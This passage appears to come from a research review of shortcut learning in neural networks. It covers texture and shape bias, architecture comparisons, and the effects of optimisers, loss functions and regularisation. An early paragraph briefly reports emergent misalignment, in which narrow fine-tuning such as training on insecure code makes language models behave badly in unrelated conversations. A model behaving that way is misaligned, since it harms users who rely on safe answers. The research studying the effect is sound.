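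The probe also helped predict mistakes. Its three highest-ranked answers included 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers, compared with 8.8% when the errors were shuffled. The pretrained model's three highest-ranked answers included 11.5%, compared with 7.3% with shuffling. Fine-tuning therefore seems to build on information that is linearly readable before fine-tuning, though these models did not have to choose between a core feature and a shortcut.

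Other evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on particular questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would do on those questions afterward. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats such effects as a kind of shortcut learning, in which a model picks up incidental properties of the training set. In one experiment, fine-tuning on financial advice from a right-leaning source moved a model's answers to the right on unrelated political topics.

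*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) changed the pretraining itself, which Lovering and colleagues did not do. Using artificial tasks, it varied how much of a misaligned version of each task a model saw during pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on that version in a single domain. For a hard task, more exposure made the behaviour spread further to other domains. The change there, as a fraction of the change in the trained domain, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, exposure made little difference. These results are consistent with pretraining mattering most for features that are hard to learn from scratch. However, the comparison covers only one easy and one hard task, and it measures how far a behaviour spreads, not which of two competing features a model uses.

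## Whether different architectures choose the same shortcut

The three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues compared all relied most on colour, but one of them also used other features, so the architectures differed more in how strongly they relied on colour than in which features they favoured. If the training data alone determined the shortcut, every architecture would favour the features in the same order, rely on the first one equally strongly and stop using it at the same switching point.

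Other researchers have made similar comparisons with photographs and sequences. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) tested image networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ghosal, Ming and Li (*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, 2022) trained transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds. Suhail and Sethi (*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, 2025) marked each class of images with a white patch in a different position. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (*What They Do When in Doubt*, 2020) trained sequence models on a few examples that fitted several rules.

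| Study | Features | Architectures | Same order? | Same strength? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Linear, slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | Yes | Yes, almost total reliance |
| Scimeca and colleagues | Colour, scale, shape, orientation | Fully connected, convolutional, transformer | Colour first in all | No |
| Park and colleagues | Artificial shapes and textures | Convolutional, transformer | Yes, texture first | Nearly (88% and 94%) |
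| Geirhos and colleagues | Shape and texture of objects | Four convolutional networks | Yes, texture first | No (57% to 83%) |
| Suhail and Sethi | Patch position, image content | Fully connected, convolutional, transformer | All used the patch | No |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Bird, background | Convolutional, transformer | Probably, bird first | No |
| Kharitonov and Chaabouni | Rules for sequences | Recurrent, convolutional, transformer | No | No |

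Agreement on order is less impressive where the shortcut, like a white patch, was extremely easy, because almost any network would find it. Texture and shape are a harder test, and researchers have measured them in many more networks.

### Texture and shape in ImageNet networks

Geirhos and colleagues made their pictures by style transfer, which keeps the outlines of one image but repaints it with the texture of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 pictures from 16 categories, using only source images that all four networks classified correctly. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, they then counted how often the answer matched the shape.

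This shape share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, compared with 95.9% for people. All four networks therefore chose texture more often than shape, though AlexNet only slightly.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference came from the data by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape share of 81%. This was 59 points higher than the same architecture trained on the ordinary photographs, a larger difference than the 26 points that separated the most and least shape-reliant of the four architectures trained on the ordinary data.

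Texture is also a good predictor in ImageNet. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9×9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When both networks were trained and tested on the repainted photographs, this version scored 10.0% and the normal ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. An optimal classifier might therefore also rely on texture to some extent, and the shape share does not separate that reliance from shortcut bias.

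### Augmentation, objective and architecture

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compared how data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the training objective and the architecture affect the shape share. The table shows some of the results. Each comparison starts from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels.

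| Change | Shape share before | Shape share after |
|---|---|---|
| Crop the centre of each photograph instead of a random part | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Add colour distortion, blur and noise | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| Also use larger crops, alter more images and train three times as long | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Predict how far a photograph has been rotated | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Match altered copies of the same photograph (SimCLR) | 21.9% | 37.0% |
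| Match altered copies by an older method (Exemplar) | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| Use AlexNet | 21.9% | 29.8% |
| Replace convolution with local attention | 23.2% | 20.2% |

Standard random crops can be as small as 8% of a photograph. A crop that small often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves its texture intact, which makes shape a less reliable guide to the label during training. Colour distortion, blur and noise instead change how the object's surface looks. Each raised the shape share when used alone, and combining them raised it further.

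SimCLR's apparently large effect on shape share may come from its colour distortion and blur rather than its objective. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations had a shape share of 40.4%, higher than SimCLR's. The rotation objective is better evidence that the objective matters, because it also raised AlexNet's shape share, from 29.8% to 47.0%.

Hermann and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as small, and replacing convolution with attention made little difference. Some other architectures differed more. With random crops, VGG-16 had a shape share of 11.2% and AlexNet 28.2%, a gap about as large as most of those between objectives. Among three networks modelled on the primate visual system, the share ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. But changing the architecture alone never produced a majority of shape-based answers, whereas augmentation did. The most shape-based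 network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, another sign that texture is useful for classifying them.

Linear decodability would have wrongly predicted that AlexNet favours shape. Probes on its last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of the stylised pictures and the texture in 65.6%, but the network mostly classified the pictures by texture. In ResNet-50, probes identified texture more often than shape (80.9% against 66.2%).

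### Disputes about the test pictures

Wolff and Wolff's masking experiment showed how much the background texture in stylised pictures matters for a ResNet-50, and *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) applied the same idea to several architectures. As the background texture faded, the shape share rose in every model, reaching 70–80% in the vision transformers on a white background. The size of the texture region therefore affected all the architectures in the same direction, but their shape shares still differed.

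Many stylised pictures are also hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The networks named the shape in 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%. The shape share leaves out the other three quarters of the answers, which named neither. People often disagreed about the textures too.

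Kim and colleagues made 6,000 clearer pictures, some showing only a shape (such as an hourglass) and others only a texture (such as brain coral). They scored a network by how highly it ranked the right label. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the stylised pictures. However, none of the new pictures pairs a shape with a conflicting texture, so a network that recognises each equally well by itself could still follow texture whenever the two conflict.

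In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues also avoided conflicts. They weakened one feature at a time and measured how much of a network's original accuracy remained. They weakened texture by smoothing the image with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted local shape by cutting the image into a 6×6 grid and shuffling the pieces.

| Network | Accuracy kept after smoothing texture | Accuracy kept after shuffling pieces |
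|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 89% | 24% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 64% |
| Swin (transformer) | 91% | 71% |
| CLIP (transformer trained with text) | 95% | 76% |
| People | 98% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The lack of a built-in bias is well supported, since the same ResNet-50 architecture gave very different results after different training. The dependence on local shape is less certain, because the treatments removed more shape than texture. By the paper's measures, shuffling left only about 18% of the shape in an image, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling may partly reflect this larger loss of information.

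The experiment also tests whether a network can still perform well when texture is weakened, which is a different question from the one Geirhos and colleagues asked. A network might rely on texture when it is clear and use shape when texture is blurred, in which case both sets of results would be correct.

Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the same method on photographs of objects, medical images, and aerial or satellite images, and found that the type of image made a large difference. The networks trained on photographs were the most sensitive to disrupted shape, those trained on medical images to missing colour, and those trained on aerial or satellite images to smoothed texture. This is what one would expect if the data largely set the order in which networks favour features. Fields of crops, for example, differ from housing estates more in surface pattern than in outline.

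### Why artificial pictures can give a different order

AlexNet and ResNet-50 rely more on texture than shape after training on ImageNet, but Hermann and Lampinen found that both architectures represented shape better than texture on Trifeature. Predictivity could explain part of the difference. Shape and texture each predicted the label perfectly in Trifeature, whereas many dog breeds in ImageNet have similar outlines, so a network has to distinguish them partly by their coats. Random crops make shape even less reliable. The results also came from different measurements, probes for Trifeature and the networks' answers for ImageNet.

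Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is intrinsically harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter (shape) or the small letters (texture) in Navon pictures. Both tasks use the same alphabet, so the best possible accuracy is the same. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet also learned it with less data and less training. This is good evidence against the idea that convolution prevents a network from learning shape.

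Navon pictures are weaker evidence about photographs, because artificial textures may be unlike natural ones. A network has to recognise the small letters in a Navon picture by their shape, though each covers few pixels, whereas it can recognise fur or elephant skin from simpler local patterns. The order of preference also varies among artificial pictures, since the networks that Park and colleagues trained preferred texture.

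Two architectures can agree on each dataset while the order of availability changes from one dataset to the next, so "shape" and "texture" are too broad to have a fixed order. A comparison with ImageNet would need photographs in which natural shapes and textures predict the label equally often, and none of these experiments used such photographs.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional layer combines nearby pixels, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information from any of them in every layer. This could make a transformer better at recognising whole objects or at using the background.

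Ghosal and colleagues found both outcomes, depending on pretraining. They fine-tuned transformers and convolutional networks of several sizes on Waterbirds. The networks had been pretrained on either 1.3 million or 12.8 million ImageNet photographs, and the table shows their worst-group accuracy.

| Pretraining photographs | Model size | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 22 and 24 million parameters | 46.7% | 63.5% |
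| 1.3 million | 86 and 211 million parameters | 44.6% | 60.3% |
| 12.8 million | 22 and 24 million parameters | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| 12.8 million | 86 and 211 million parameters | 89.3% | 80.5% |

The convolutional networks did better than the transformers when pretrained on the smaller dataset, but worse when pretrained on the larger one. For the smaller models, the larger dataset added 39 points to the transformer's accuracy and 12 to the convolutional network's. Model size mattered less, and larger models of these types did better only after pretraining on the larger dataset. Testing with only one of the datasets would have made one architecture look better in general, when its advantage depends on the pretraining.

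Part of the improvement came from better recognition of birds, since the smaller transformer's average accuracy also rose, from 84.5% to 96.3%. Ghosal and colleagues also measured the effect of the background more directly by placing the same bird on water and on land and checking how often a correct answer stayed the same. The rate rose from 74.3% to 93.3% for the smaller transformer and from 78.7% to 88.9% for the convolutional network. The ranking reversed again, but the gap between the architectures was smaller. The comparison is imperfect because the transformers with less pretraining had also been trained with different image alterations.

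The CelebA task was to recognise grey hair, which was more common among the men in the training images. After the larger pretraining, worst-group accuracy was 91.5% for the smaller transformer and 87.7% for the convolutional network of similar size.

Suhail and Sethi trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers on small images of digits, clothing, house numbers and objects. Each class had a 4×4 white patch in its own position. All three architectures were almost perfect on new images with the patches and much worse on images without them. Transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least.

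That ranking may apply only to shortcuts based on position. As in the star-and-moon problem, a convolutional network's shared detectors make position harder to use, whereas a vision transformer receives position information with every piece of the image. Small transformers without pretraining may also be worse at recognising the images. This would lower their accuracy when the shortcut patch is absent, even if they relied on it no more than the other networks did.

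Differences within the transformer family can matter as much as differences between families. Kim and colleagues found that Swin and CMT, two designs that combine local details before relating distant parts of an image, recognised isolated shapes better than the standard vision transformer. They also tested large pretrained transformers from OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Both groups preferred shape on the clearer pictures, but two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no significant preference on the stylised ones.

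### Different switching points

Few experiments lower a shortcut's predictivity in steps for more than one architecture. Park and colleagues did so with textured digits, using a tiny convolutional network and a tiny attention-based one. They first trained each network on data in which texture matched the digit at a chosen rate, then for one more epoch on data in which texture strongly predicted the digit. The table shows how the networks classified pictures in which texture and digit conflicted.

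| Match rate in the first stage | Convolutional: digit / texture | Attention: digit / texture |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% / 14% | 95% / 2% |
| 100% | 3% / 90% | 48% / 40% |

At a match rate of 75%, the convolutional network followed texture in 78% of these pictures and the digit in 13%. It switched from digit to texture somewhere between 25% and 75%, while the attention network still slightly favoured the digit at 100%. These results also reflect the second stage, which exposed both networks to a strong shortcut. But both had the same sequence of training data, so the difference must come from the networks or from how they were trained.

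In a second experiment, Park and colleagues laid ten artificial textures over photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained two convolutional networks from scratch, and linear classifiers on seven fixed representations. Six of the representations came from image networks such as ResNet-50, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, and the seventh was raw pixels.

| Texture matches the label | Trained from scratch: object / texture | Fixed representations: object / texture |
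|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 31% / 7% | 57% / 5% |
| 25% | 24% / 29% | 55% / 10% |
| 50% | 15% / 56% | 51% / 18% |
| 75% | 9% / 75% | 45% / 29% |
| 100% | 0% / 100% | 11% / 86% |

The networks trained from scratch switched to texture at match rates between 10% and 25%, while the linear classifiers switched only between 75% and 100%. Most of this gap is probably due to differences in how well they could recognise the objects. When texture was useless, the networks trained from scratch identified only 31% of the objects, so an optimal classifier with the same ability would also switch to texture at a low match rate. A low switching point can therefore result from poor recognition of the core feature rather than a strong bias toward the shortcut.

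These figures are averages over models, so they do not show whether convolutional networks and transformers switched at different rates. A change in the confidence interval suggests indirectly that models differed. The 95% interval for the estimated effect of the match rate on texture choices was 0.29 to 0.46, but it widened to 0.23 to 0.52 when the calculation treated each model as a single unit.

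### Sequence models that choose opposite rules

Kharitonov and Chaabouni provide the clearest evidence against a fixed order. They trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and a transformer to turn one sequence of symbols into another. Several rules fitted the training examples but gave different answers on new inputs.

- **Counting or memorising.** The only training example turned 40 copies of *a* into 40 copies of *b*. A model could learn to output as many symbols as it received, or always to output 40.
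- **Multiplying, adding or memorising.** The only example turned 20 copies of *a* into 40 of *b*, which fits doubling, adding 20 or always giving 40.
- **Middle or fifth symbol.** In four examples such as *aaaabaaaa* → *b*, the answer was both the middle symbol and the fifth. For *aaabaaa*, the middle symbol is *b* and the fifth is *a*.
- **Composing or memorising.** Each of 40 input symbols had its own output symbol. For 36 of them, the model also saw that the word "thrice" before the symbol meant writing the output three times. For the other four, it could apply "thrice" or ignore it.

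They trained each model from 100 random starts and counted how many runs followed one rule on every test input. The LSTM in the table includes attention.

| Task | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting or memorising | Counted (99%) | Memorised (over 90%) | Memorised (over 97%) |
| Multiplying, adding or memorising | Multiplied (98%) | Memorised (100%) | Memorised (100%) |
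| Middle or fifth symbol | Middle (30%) | Fifth (100%) | Middle (69%) |
| Composing or memorising | Neither perfectly | Composed (75%) | Memorised (82%) |

No two architectures had the same set of preferences. The transformer and the convolutional network agreed on the first two tasks and chose opposite rules on the last two. Changing the size of the models or other settings reversed a preference in only 3 of 136 cases, so the differences are not specific to one configuration. However, in the choice between the middle and the fifth symbol, models moved towards the fifth when dropout was low.

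The rule the LSTM learned also depended on the length of the example. Without attention, it multiplied in 94% of runs after an example with 20 input symbols, but added in 95% of runs after one with 10. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest that the LSTM avoids adding large numbers.

They also measured the description length of each rule by prequential coding, the method used by Lovering et al. and Marty et al. For the convolutional network, the description length was almost zero for the fifth-symbol rule and 203 nats for the middle-symbol rule (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the transformer, it was 35 nats for the fifth-symbol rule and less than 5 for the middle-symbol rule. Which rule was simpler therefore depended on the architecture.

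The measurement overlaps with the outcome, so this result is not a forecast. The coding starts with a network already trained on the ambiguous examples, then adds a penalty whenever the network assigns a low probability to the rule's answer. A network that already follows a rule therefore automatically gets a low penalty for it. The finding that architectures differ does not depend on this measure, because the networks' answers show the difference directly.

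The tasks differ greatly from ordinary shortcut learning. Three of them provide only one to four training examples, so the choice depends almost entirely on the model. In Waterbirds, by contrast, thousands of images influence the choice, and a few of them contradict the shortcut. The results disprove the claim that the choice depends only on the features, but they do not show how often architectures would disagree on a large dataset.

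### Activation functions and the preference for simple functions

*Neural Redshift* used networks with random parameters to find which components shared by ordinary architectures make them favour simple functions. It evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the output varied from one point to the next. It classed smooth outputs as simple and outputs that change back and forth over short distances as complex.

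Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard range, pushed networks towards simple functions. Multiplying activations by each other, as attention does, pushed networks towards complex functions. Layer width made no difference.

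Many convolutional networks and transformers therefore share components that bias them in the same direction. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* reported that deeper ReLU networks relied more on an amplified shortcut. But amplifying a shortcut doesn't change how simple its rule is, so the two findings about depth concern different kinds of availability.

A network can be built without a preference for simple functions. *Neural Redshift* describes one made from sine waves in which every frequency is equally likely before training. With random parameters its output looked like noise, and training produced a practically useless model. But a weaker preference can help. In a test of remainder arithmetic with three levels of difficulty, ReLU networks fitted all the training examples but solved new ones only at the easiest level. Some networks with other activation functions solved new examples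 at all three levels when the experimenters adjusted the scale of the units' inputs.

Researchers also tested whether the starting parameters or the architecture causes the preference. An architecture biased towards simple functions still did not learn a complex solution when training began from parameters that computed a complex function. The behaviour measured in an untrained network may therefore be a symptom of the architecture's bias, so changing the starting parameters need not change which feature the network learns.

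Teney and colleagues found activation functions for the ten-class MNIST-CIFAR task. These functions provide the most direct evidence about shortcuts, because the data stayed the same. Each function was a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve accuracy on validation images. They repeated this from new random parameters, which produced functions that worked in newly trained networks.

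The function tuned for photographs raised accuracy from the photograph alone above the 10% expected by chance, but accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Architecture can therefore change which of two fixed features a network learns to use, at least until longer training makes it rely on the digit again.

The same search suggests why researchers rarely see such reversals in practice. On four ordinary image datasets, Teney and colleagues found activation functions that were barely more accurate than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth variant that many current networks use. Designers who choose components for their accuracy on images will tend to choose similar ones, and those components favour simple functions.

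## How the loss function and the optimiser alter the choice

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can rely on different features, because the loss function and the optimiser also affect what they learn. The effect of the loss and optimiser is clearest when a linear rule on the core feature predicts every training label correctly, since a shortcut that is sometimes wrong then offers no obvious advantage.

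### Geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that linear classifiers still used the shortcut on tasks of this kind. They traced this to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

Geometric skew matters because cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores grow, even after a classifier gets every training example right, so the weights keep growing. Over a very long training run, a linear classifier approaches the max-margin rule. An example's margin is its score for the correct label, and the max-margin rule gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights.

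Suppose a classifier computes *w*₁ × core + *w*₂ × shortcut. In the positive class, the core feature is 0.5 for hard examples and 2 for clear ones. The shortcut is 1 when it matches the label and −1 when it conflicts. In the negative class, all these signs are reversed. Conflicting examples are rare, and all those in the training set are clear ones.

A rule that uses only the core feature must satisfy 0.5*w*₁ ≥ 1, so it needs a weight of 2. A rule that uses both features must satisfy

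0.5*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 1 (hard examples with a matching shortcut)

2*w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 1 (clear examples with a conflicting shortcut)

The smallest solution is *w*₁ = 0.8 and *w*₂ = 0.6. Their overall size, √(0.8² + 0.6²), is 1, half that of the core-only rule. But a new example that is both hard and conflicting gets a score of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the rule misclassifies it. If the training set had contained even one such example, the max-margin rule would have been *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 0.

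Real data seem to have this skew. On handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples required larger weights, probably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. The few conflicting examples therefore need smaller weights than the whole dataset does. If *r* is the size of the smaller weights divided by that of the larger, and the shortcut is always 1 or −1, they prove that the shortcut's weight lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. At *r* = 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. In the example above, *r* is 0.25, and the bounds only place the weight between 0 and 3.

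### Statistical skew

If the core feature is always exactly 1 or −1, the max-margin rule ignores the shortcut. But gradient descent takes a very long time to reach that rule, because the shortcut gains weight in the first steps and the gradients then become too small to correct this quickly.

Exponential loss, *e*^(−margin), behaves like cross-entropy on examples that the classifier gets clearly right. Under this loss, the shortcut's weight levels off at ½ log(0.95/0.05), or about 1.47. The core feature's weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time.

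| Training time (steps × learning rate) | Shortcut's weight as a share of the core feature's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 11% |

The core feature always has the larger weight here, so this classifier never follows the shortcut when the two features conflict, though it is slow to drop the shortcut. A linear model trained with squared-error loss drops it exponentially fast.

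To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with a matching shortcut and one with a conflicting shortcut. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change where the max-margin boundary lies, so they add statistical skew without geometric skew. A fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on photographs both relied more on the shortcut after training on the duplicated data.

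### Large margins and memorised exceptions

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute shortcut learning to the preference for large margins. In their main example, the core feature is 1 or −1 and always equals the label. The shortcut is 10 or −10, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The other 298 inputs are random noise. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples until its loss was about a billionth. It classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut was usually wrong.

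Because the shortcut is large, a weight of 0.1 on it does as much for a matching example as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The classifier still has to fit the exceptions, which it can do by memorising their noise. With 298 noise inputs, one example's noise is almost unrelated to another's, so weights that copy the noise of one exception raise that exception's score and barely affect the other examples. With a single exception, a rule that combines the shortcut with memorised noise has weights of total size about 0.2, compared with 1 for a rule that uses only the core feature.

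Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin rule depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if exceptions are rare, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs for the number of exceptions. The theorem does not give the constants in these conditions, so it may not cover their own experiment, which had about 100 exceptions. Memorising all of them would take noise weights larger than 1, which would remove the advantage of using the shortcut alone. Slow training, as in statistical skew, may therefore explain part of the result.

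Their remedy is to reward equal margins instead of large ones. On these data, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin must use only the core feature, as long as there are more examples than inputs. They tested four loss functions that stop rewarding a margin once it passes a certain size. One follows cross-entropy up to a threshold and then rises again, and another is the penalty used in spectral decoupling. The table shows worst-group accuracy. They chose the training settings for the first two rows using group labels in the validation data, and those for the last two without those labels.

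| | CelebA (hair colour) | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Four margin losses, with group labels | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Cross-entropy, without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Four margin losses, without group labels | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat cross-entropy on all three datasets, but each figure averages only two runs, and the new losses had separate settings for each class, which may also have corrected for unequal class sizes. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing, much as the new losses do.

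### When equal margins favour the shortcut

Controlling the margin does not always help, as Lim and colleagues showed for linear networks. For a small score *f*, cross-entropy is close to log 2 − *yf*/2 + *f*²/8. A strong penalty on *f*² keeps *f* small, so the whole loss becomes nearly quadratic and the classifier makes the same decisions as one trained with squared error.

Whether that helps depends on how much the core feature varies. The table shows the weights each approach would eventually reach in the earlier two-feature classifier, with a shortcut of 1 or −1 that matches 95% of the labels.

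| Size of the core feature | Max-margin weights (core, shortcut) | Squared-error weights (core, shortcut) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 or 2, equally often | 2, 0 | 0.28, 0.59 |
| 0.5 or 2, but always 2 in conflicting examples | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.30, 0.58 |

In the middle row, the max-margin rule ignores the shortcut, while the squared-error rule follows it in every conflict, because the core feature contributes only 2 × 0.28 = 0.55 even in a clear example. Squared error penalises scores that are too high as well as too low. The core feature varies in size, so it cannot give every example the same score, and the constant shortcut helps to even the scores out.

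Equal margins work best when the core feature never varies, as in Puli and colleagues' linear task. Birds in photographs vary a lot in how easy they are to recognise. The margin losses still helped on Waterbirds, possibly because a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can give a clear bird and a blurred one similar scores.

### Optimisers that learn features more evenly

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes gradients on small batches of examples and moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the weights on features with a strong signal grow first. Adam, a common alternative, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones.

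Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD and Adam on data like the slabs of Shah and colleagues. One input was nearly enough to predict the label by itself, and another helped only through a nonlinear rule. They proved that gradient descent makes a small two-layer network use only the first input, whereas a simplified version of Adam makes it use both. In experiments, Adam also did better than SGD on six datasets with shortcuts, including Waterbirds and MNIST-CIFAR.

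Shah and colleagues found that changing the optimiser made no difference. This may be because they rotated their data, so each input coordinate mixed all the features. Adam evens out the step sizes of individual weights, so it can treat two features differently only if they reach the network through different weights.

Muon, a newer optimiser that is popular for training language models, does not have this limitation. It treats the update to a layer as a matrix, uses singular value decomposition to split it into directions, and gives every direction the same strength. In Dragutinović and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or Not to Use Muon*, the effect is easiest to see in a two-layer linear network that starts from tiny weights. If a feature's full strength is *s*, the strength σ that the network has learned so far changes as follows:

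- Gradient descent: dσ/d*t* = 2σ(*s* − σ)
- Simplified Muon: σ = *t*² until it reaches *s*

If gradient descent starts with σ = 0.001 for two features with strengths of 4 and 1, it learns less than 2% of the weaker feature by the time it has learned 95% of the stronger one. Muon has learned only a quarter of the stronger feature when it finishes learning the weaker one.

Dragutinović and Ranganath tested how the choice of optimiser affects shortcut learning by adding a pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different place for each class. Every training image had the pixel, so the digit's shape and the pixel's position each predicted the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD, Adam or Muon and tracked its accuracy on images without the pixel. Under all three optimisers, that accuracy rose and then declined as the network began to use the pixel.

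The optimiser with the highest peak accuracy depended on the pixel's brightness. At the default brightness of 1, SGD did better than Muon and Adam, but the ranking reversed at about 3.5. Above that, SGD's accuracy dropped sharply, while Muon's hardly changed.

The proposed explanation is that SGD learns whichever feature dominates first. When the pixel is faint, the digit dominates, and the network can become good at classifying digits before it learns to use the pixel. When the pixel is bright, SGD learns it first, and learning the digit then does little to reduce the loss. Muon learns both from the start, so the pixel's brightness matters less. The theory covers only part of this, because each feature in the linear network has its own output, whereas the pixel and the digit compete to predict the same label.

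Peak accuracy also overstates the performance of all three optimisers, since stopping at the peak requires images that lack the shortcut. The reversal still occurred when only 95% or 90% of the training images had a pixel. SGD again did better with faint pixels and worse with bright ones, this time on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. Linear probes decoded both features perfectly from the last hidden layer under either SGD or Muon, so the optimisers changed how much the network used each feature, not whether it was decodable.

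This result qualifies the more favourable account of Muon in *How Muon’s Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, by Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, which compared optimisers on imbalanced data. In its test with coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 99% of images, every optimiser eventually learned the digits, and Muon did so fastest. Colour is an easy feature that covers many pixels, so this test resembles the bright-pixel case, where learning evenly helps.

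### Regularisation and network size

The weight decay penalty can create reliance on a shortcut where there was none. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed linear regression in which the label depends only on the core feature, plus noise. To measure reliance, they replaced the core feature with an unrelated one and calculated how much the output still varied with the original label. With no penalty and more examples than input variables, reliance was zero on average. It rose as the penalty increased, then fell again as a very strong penalty pushed the output towards zero.

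A version with one number per feature shows why. The core feature equals the label, and the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time. The table lists each feature's contribution to the output (core first, then shortcut) for different penalties on the squared weights.

| Penalty | Shortcut the same size as the core feature | Shortcut twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0 | 1.00, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73, 0.23 | 0.68, 0.28 |
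| 1 | 0.37, 0.28 | 0.26, 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.08, 0.07 | 0.07, 0.24 |

The penalty favours using two correlated features over relying on one. If the features are the same size, the core feature always contributes more than the shortcut. If the shortcut is twice as large as the core feature, it contributes more once the penalty exceeds about 0.29, even though the data have not changed.

Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the best results on ordinary test data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and core inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, this penalty lies in the range where reliance is above zero and increases with the penalty. Some of that reliance is sensible, because a correlated feature helps average out noise when data are limited.

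They also explain why a large network may rely on a shortcut without any explicit penalty. They studied a very wide network whose first layer keeps its random weights while only the output weights train. It makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

2*d* × (*q*/*n* + *λ*/*p*), up to a constant set by the activation function

where 2*d* is the number of inputs, *n* the number of examples, *p* the number of hidden units, *λ* the explicit penalty and *q* the strength of the activation function's nonlinear part. Even when *λ* is zero, *q* leaves some penalty in place. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 for tanh, which produced clear reliance on the shortcut, and about 0.005 for a nearly linear activation, which produced almost none. Ordinary two-layer ReLU networks on coloured digits and photographs also kept relying on the shortcut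 when the penalty was close to zero, though the theorem does not cover them.

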